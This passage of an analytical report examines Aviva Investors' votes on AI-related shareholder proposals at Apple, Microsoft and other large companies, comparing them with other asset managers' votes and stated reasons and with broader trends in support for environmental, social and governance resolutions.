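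Apple's board said the company "already provides all the information requested" about its AI data privacy practices, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's board gets the DEI and AI results it wanted*. The board also objected that NLPC had criticised OpenAI instead of raising any specific problem with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. NLPC answered that the partnership was the problem. In *NLPC Proposal* (2025), it accused Apple of keeping its own AI "privacy friendly" while leaving unethical data collection to OpenAI and Meta in return for large fees. Aviva Investors evidently gave this argument some weight, since half of its reason concerned OpenAI.

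In July 2025, five months after the vote, Apple named four sources of training data: web pages, licensed material, public datasets and synthetic (computer-generated) data. It also stressed that its web crawler obeyed websites' instructions about what it may collect, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet. There is no evidence that the vote prompted this. NLPC had also wanted much more than a list of sources; it had asked for an assessment of the risks and of how well Apple's safeguards worked.

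### Whether the two data votes are consistent

Aviva Investors says it judges each company in context, so voting differently on the same request is not in itself inconsistent. Apple had a weaker record of reporting on AI than Microsoft, and a year earlier more than a third of its shareholders had voted for a basic account of how it used AI. The Siri case was also about Apple's own handling of personal information, one of NLPC's main concerns. A manager could reasonably ask for a report only from Apple, which had disclosed less.

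A later lawsuit has made the vote at Apple look more prescient. The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026), which shareholders brought on the company's behalf, alleges that Apple trained its own models on Books3, a dataset of about 196,640 pirated books. Aviva Investors did not mention Books3 in its reason for the vote, but the report would have covered this kind of risk, which does not depend on OpenAI.

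The part of the reason about OpenAI applies at least as well to Microsoft, which was also OpenAI's partner and faced copyright suits of its own. It is hard to see why OpenAI's legal troubles would justify a report from Apple but not from Microsoft, which was more closely connected to them.

Aviva Investors' two reasons at Microsoft's 2024 meeting are also hard to reconcile. On misinformation, the firm complained that Microsoft had not shown whether its safeguards worked. The data proposal would have made Microsoft explain how it measured whether its data safeguards worked. Aviva Investors answered that Microsoft's practices were sufficient, but NLPC had asked for a report on those practices, and shareholders learn little from good practices that the company has not described. The firm did not identify anything that Microsoft had disclosed about data but not about misinformation.

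Judging by the published reasons, Aviva Investors' votes look more inconsistent than consistent. The only relevant differences between the two companies are the Siri lawsuit and Microsoft's fuller general reporting, and Aviva Investors mentioned only the lawsuit. It may have had better reasons that it did not publish, perhaps from talks with Microsoft. It may also have changed its mind between December and February.

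### Microsoft's December 2025 meeting

NLPC filed the data proposal at Microsoft again for the meeting on 5 December 2025. It kept the central phrase about "real or potential unethical or improper usage of external data", according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*. After the meeting, NLPC said its concerns included the copyright suits, the relationship with OpenAI and Microsoft's history of collecting customers' data (National Legal and Policy Center, 2025). It also argued that Microsoft's closeness to the US government could help officials get around constitutional limits on collecting citizens' data.

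Support for the training data proposal fell from 36% to 13.36%, according to Microsoft (2025). The oil and gas proposal also returned and received 8.75%. A third AI proposal, for a report on the risk that generative AI is biased against religious or political views, received 0.69%. There was no misinformation proposal, so Aviva Investors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had filled the gaps Aviva saw in 2024.

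Aviva Investors' votes on these three proposals were not found. The vote on data would be the most useful, because a second vote against would suggest that the firm really did consider Microsoft's practices sufficient, while a vote in favour would make its position at Microsoft consistent with its position at Apple.

Apple's next meeting could not settle the question, because its 2026 ballot had no AI proposals, according to the British voting-research firm Manifest.

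## How the record compares with other asset managers and with Aviva Investors' other votes

Aviva Investors voted in favour 12 times out of 15, which could mean that it was unusually keen on AI oversight, or only that it voted as most European managers did. Stewart and Meng also recorded how 34 other managers voted on the same proposals. The table compares Aviva's votes with those of two other British managers (Aberdeen and Legal & General), Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the US firms BlackRock and Vanguard.

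| Proposal | Aviva Investors | Aberdeen | Legal & General | Norges Bank | BlackRock | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024, board oversight of AI | For | For | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Alphabet 2024, misinformation | For | For | For | For | Against | Against |
| Alphabet 2024, targeted advertising | For | For | For | For | For | Against |
| Amazon 2024, new board committee | For | For | For | Against | Against | Against |
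| Apple 2024, use of AI | For | For | For | For | Against | Against |
| Apple 2025, training data | For | For | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Chipotle 2024, AI and the workforce | Against | For | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Meta 2024, misinformation | For | For | For | For | Against | Against |
| Meta 2024, targeted advertising | For | For | For | For | Against | Against |
| Microsoft 2023, misinformation | For | Against | Against | For | Against | Against |
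| Microsoft 2024, oil and gas | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Microsoft 2024, misinformation | For | Against | Against | For | Against | Against |
| Microsoft 2024, training data | Against | For | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Netflix 2024, use and oversight of AI | For | For | For | For | Against | Against |
| Warner Bros. Discovery 2024, use and oversight of AI | For | For | For | For | Against | Against |
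| Votes in favour | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes that differ from Aviva Investors' | – | 4 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 12 |

### Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Chipotle

Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, two US entertainment companies, faced the same proposal in June 2024. It would have required each company to publish a report on how it used AI, how its board oversaw that use and what ethical guidelines it had adopted. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) links the 2024 AI proposals at media companies to the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023, in which AI was a major issue.

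Aviva Investors voted for the proposals at Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, which won 43% and 24% of the vote respectively. It had supported a similar request at Apple that February. Schroders was the only European manager to vote against either proposal, because it feared that the report would reveal commercially sensitive information. Aberdeen thought the wording left each company free to withhold such information. It also pointed out that AI had already disrupted labour relations in the industry.

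On 6 June, the day of the Netflix meeting, Aviva Investors voted against an AI proposal at the restaurant chain Chipotle Mexican Grill. The proposal asked for a report on the principles guiding how the company handled the effects of AI and automation on its workers, and it won 19% of the vote. This was one of the votes on which Aviva differed most from other European managers. Eleven of the 14 European managers that voted were in favour, and only Norges Bank and Schroders joined Aviva in voting against.

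The study gives no reason for Aviva's vote. Schroders again worried about sensitive information and saw no material risk to Chipotle's workforce in the near term. Legal & General expected the report to help Chipotle recruit and keep staff. Aviva Investors may have thought AI mattered less at a restaurant chain than at Netflix, but it supported better disclosure of pay at JD Sports a year later, which suggests it had some concern for workers' conditions.

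### Why the totals mislead

Aviva Investors' support rate was typical for a European manager. It backed 80% of the 15 proposals and six of the seven significant ones. The 15 European managers averaged 77% over all the proposals and 84% over the significant ones. Six had a higher overall rate than Aviva Investors, including Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea, which supported every proposal they voted on. Seven had a lower rate, and Aberdeen had the same rate.

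The 20 US managers averaged 30% support. State Street and Vanguard supported none of the proposals, while MFS, the most supportive, backed 82% of those it voted on. Most US managers had not yet published their votes on the four latest proposals, so the US and European averages cover different sets of votes. Excluding those four proposals for all managers raises the European average to about 85% and the US average to about 31%, which widens the gap slightly.

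All 15 European managers supported five of the proposals: the two on misinformation at Alphabet and Meta, the two on targeted advertising, and the one on Apple's use of AI. Aviva Investors' votes on these five set it apart from American managers but not from European ones. Nearly all the European managers also supported the proposals at Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. They were divided on the other eight, and Aviva Investors supported five of those.

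Two of those five were about boards. Seven of the 15 European managers voted to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI, and nine voted for the new committee at Amazon. Aviva Investors supported both, so it was more willing than many of its European peers to back shareholder requests for changes to a board's duties.

Aberdeen backed the same number of proposals as Aviva Investors, 12, but the two firms voted differently on four. Each opposed three proposals, and the only one they both opposed was on oil and gas at Microsoft. If each had picked its three at random, they would have differed on about five votes on average, so their agreement was little better than chance.

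Norges Bank backed only nine proposals but differed from Aviva on three. It opposed all three that Aviva opposed, plus the two on boards and the one on training data at Apple. If Norges Bank had picked its six at random, they would have included all three of Aviva's about 4% of the time (20 of 455 possible combinations). That makes a shared way of judging proposals more plausible, though one close match is less surprising when there are many managers to compare.

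Allianz also differed from Aviva on three proposals, but this follows from the totals, since Allianz supported every proposal and Aviva opposed three.

Norges Bank and Aviva Investors cast the same four votes at Microsoft, where Aberdeen and Legal & General took the opposite side on every proposal except oil and gas. When Legal & General opposed the 2024 misinformation proposal, it called Microsoft a leader in disclosing and managing the risks of generative AI. Aviva Investors split its votes on the training data proposals at Microsoft and Apple, while Norges Bank opposed both, saying each time that it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk.

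### Reasons for and against

Opponents most often thought the company already disclosed enough or had adequate policies. Some found a request too specific or too burdensome, and a few worried about commercial secrets. Stewart and Meng found no manager that opposed a proposal because the issue was immaterial, although Schroders came close to doing so at Chipotle.

Supporters often agreed the company's existing disclosure was useful, but thought more disclosure would help shareholders judge a material risk. Supporters of changes to board oversight tended to stress that the company could decide how to make them.

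The two sides usually agreed that AI posed risks and disagreed about how much a company still had to explain. Aviva's published reasons fit this pattern. Aviva did not call any proposal too prescriptive in its seven usable reasons, whereas BlackRock often made that complaint and Norges Bank made it in some of its reasons.

Many of these reasons are stock text. BlackRock answered four proposals with the same sentence, saying the request was unclear, too prescriptive, outside shareholders' purview or unduly constraining, without specifying which. It also opposed an advertising assessment at Meta, saying disclosure there was sufficient, but nine days later supported the very similar one at Alphabet, saying it wanted to speed up the company's progress on social issues. Like Aviva Investors, BlackRock treated near-identical proposals differently without explaining why.

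Asset managers with a published AI policy did not always support AI proposals. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, reports that Legal & General expects companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk. Legal & General set out its expectations in October 2023, but eight months later it voted against giving Alphabet's audit committee that responsibility. Aviva Investors, for which no comparable policy was found, voted in favour.

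### The gap between Europe and the United States

The gap is older than AI proposals. Stewart, Meng and Rennell, in *Voting on ESG*, followed managers' votes on significant environmental and social resolutions over five proxy years. Average support among 20 large US firms fell from a peak of 54% in 2021 to 31% in 2024, while 15 European firms stayed at around 95% or 96%. (Morningstar's later publications put the US figure for 2024 at 35%.)

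Morningstar's *5 Charts on Asset Manager Support for Sustainability Resolutions* (2026) attributes the gap to different views of fiduciary duty (a manager's legal duty to act in its clients' interests) and of which issues are financially material. Larger US managers also tended to be less supportive than smaller ones, which Morningstar thinks may be because they face more scrutiny. US politicians have attacked large managers over their environmental and social commitments, and many of these managers have left joint climate initiatives.

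Majority Action adds that European and British rules on fiduciary duty allow more explicitly for environmental and social concerns, and that the European Union's AI Act has made good AI governance a legal obligation for companies rather than a voluntary practice. The Act may have made AI more prominent for European investors, but it cannot explain why the gap on other subjects was already more than 40 points in 2021.

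Fiduciary law is also only a partial explanation. US sustainable funds operate under the same law as the large US firms, yet Stewart and colleagues found that these funds cast just over 60% of their votes on significant resolutions in 2024 in favour, about twice the large firms' rate. Clients' instructions to a fund must matter as well.

US and European managers were closer together on AI than on other subjects. US managers supported 41% of the significant AI resolutions, compared with 35% of significant environmental and social ones in the 2024 proxy year. European managers supported 84% and 96% respectively. Stewart and Meng infer that US managers saw AI oversight as more financially material than many other social issues, and that Europeans found it a more nuanced question. With only seven significant AI resolutions, one or two unusual proposals could account for much of the difference.

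### Other managers' votes in 2025 and 2026

Some managers have published their votes at the 2025 meetings for which Aviva's votes were not found. At Amazon's meeting in May, Norges Bank Investment Management voted against the proposals for an assessment of how the board oversaw AI's human rights risks and for a report on training data, giving the same reason as at Microsoft and Apple. It supported three other shareholder proposals at the meeting, including one for an independent audit of warehouse working conditions, so it was not simply siding with management.

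The British manager Ruffer supported two of the three AI proposals at Alphabet in 2025, on outside data and on targeted advertising, according to its *Voting spotlight*. It opposed the third, on religious and political bias in generative AI, because Alphabet already acknowledged bias as a limitation of its models and explained how it dealt with the problem. These votes are only weak evidence of how Aviva Investors voted at that meeting.

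Large US managers did not become more supportive of social proposals. In 2025, Vanguard backed none of the 142 it voted on and BlackRock backed 2.6% of 153, according to *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

Norges Bank moved the other way on some AI proposals in 2026. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that it backed a proposal at Alphabet on the risks of governments' use of Google's cloud and AI. The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* reported that it supported an assessment of AI and data privacy at Meta. The votes of a manager up to February 2025, including those of Aviva Investors, may therefore not reliably predict its later votes.

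### Aviva Investors' support for other shareholder resolutions

Aviva Investors supported AI proposals much more often than social proposals in general. Ten of the 15 AI votes took place in the first half of 2024, and the firm supported nine of those ten proposals. It reports that it supported 58% of 221 social shareholder resolutions in the same six months. The comparison is rough because the firm may have classed some of the AI proposals as governance resolutions.

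Other shareholders also preferred AI proposals, which received average adjusted support of 30%, compared with 16% for the 400 environmental and social resolutions of the 2024 proxy year. Aviva's preference may therefore reflect the quality of the proposals, or the companies that received them, as much as its own view of AI.

Aviva Investors' support for social resolutions fell to 46% of 138 resolutions in the first half of 2025. Average support across the market fell from 12.6% to 8.6% over the same period. Aviva Investors linked the wider decline to politics, especially in the United States, and to investors' closer attention to whether resolutions were too prescriptive.

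A year later, Aviva Investors (2026) gave a different figure for the first half of 2025, saying it had supported 36.3% of 168 social resolutions. It did not explain the change, but the percentage seems to have fallen mainly because the newer count includes more resolutions. The earlier figure, 46% of 138, is about 63 resolutions supported, and the newer one is 61. The count of environmental resolutions likewise rose from 99 to 104, while the number supported went from about 58 to 57.

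So the firm seems to have added resolutions that it had almost always declined to support. Anti-ESG resolutions, whose filers want companies to do less on environmental and social issues, are the obvious candidates. Aviva Investors had left them out of a 2024 figure of 62% for climate and social proposals, and the later figures for that half-year give a similar 60% for environmental and social proposals combined. This is an inference, and the firm may also have moved some resolutions between categories.

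In the older series, support for social resolutions fell from 58% in the first half of 2024 to 46% in the first half of 2025. In the newer one, it fell from 36.3% in 2025 to 24.6% in 2026. The two series should be kept separate, because part of the 33-point difference between the first figure and the last comes from the change in counting.

### AI governance in 2026

Over the same year, Aviva's support for governance resolutions rose from 33.1% to 45.6%. This group included the AI proposals that Aviva Investors "widely supported" and proposals to abolish supermajority voting rules, which require more than a simple majority for certain decisions.

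The firm named no companies and gave no separate figure for AI. Its remark may not cover requests for reports on misinformation or human rights, which would more naturally count as social proposals. Aviva could have supported most proposals on board oversight of AI while becoming less willing to back the kinds of report request that made up most of its 2024 record.

Average shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These percentages are of all votes, including the founders'. Proposals on AI governance received especially low support in 2026. If Aviva Investors backed the one at Alphabet, it was in a small minority.

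Aviva Investors linked the fall in the number of shareholder proposals to the SEC and Texas rule changes. Among the technology companies, the SEC change had its clearest effect at Amazon. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none went to a vote. Alphabet sought to exclude one proposal in 2026 and Meta none, so the new process made much less difference at those companies.

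The US rules may explain less of the overall decline in Aviva's figures. The firm counted 255 fewer resolutions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and governance resolutions account for 205 of that drop. Its count also covers all the meetings where it voted, including those outside the United States.
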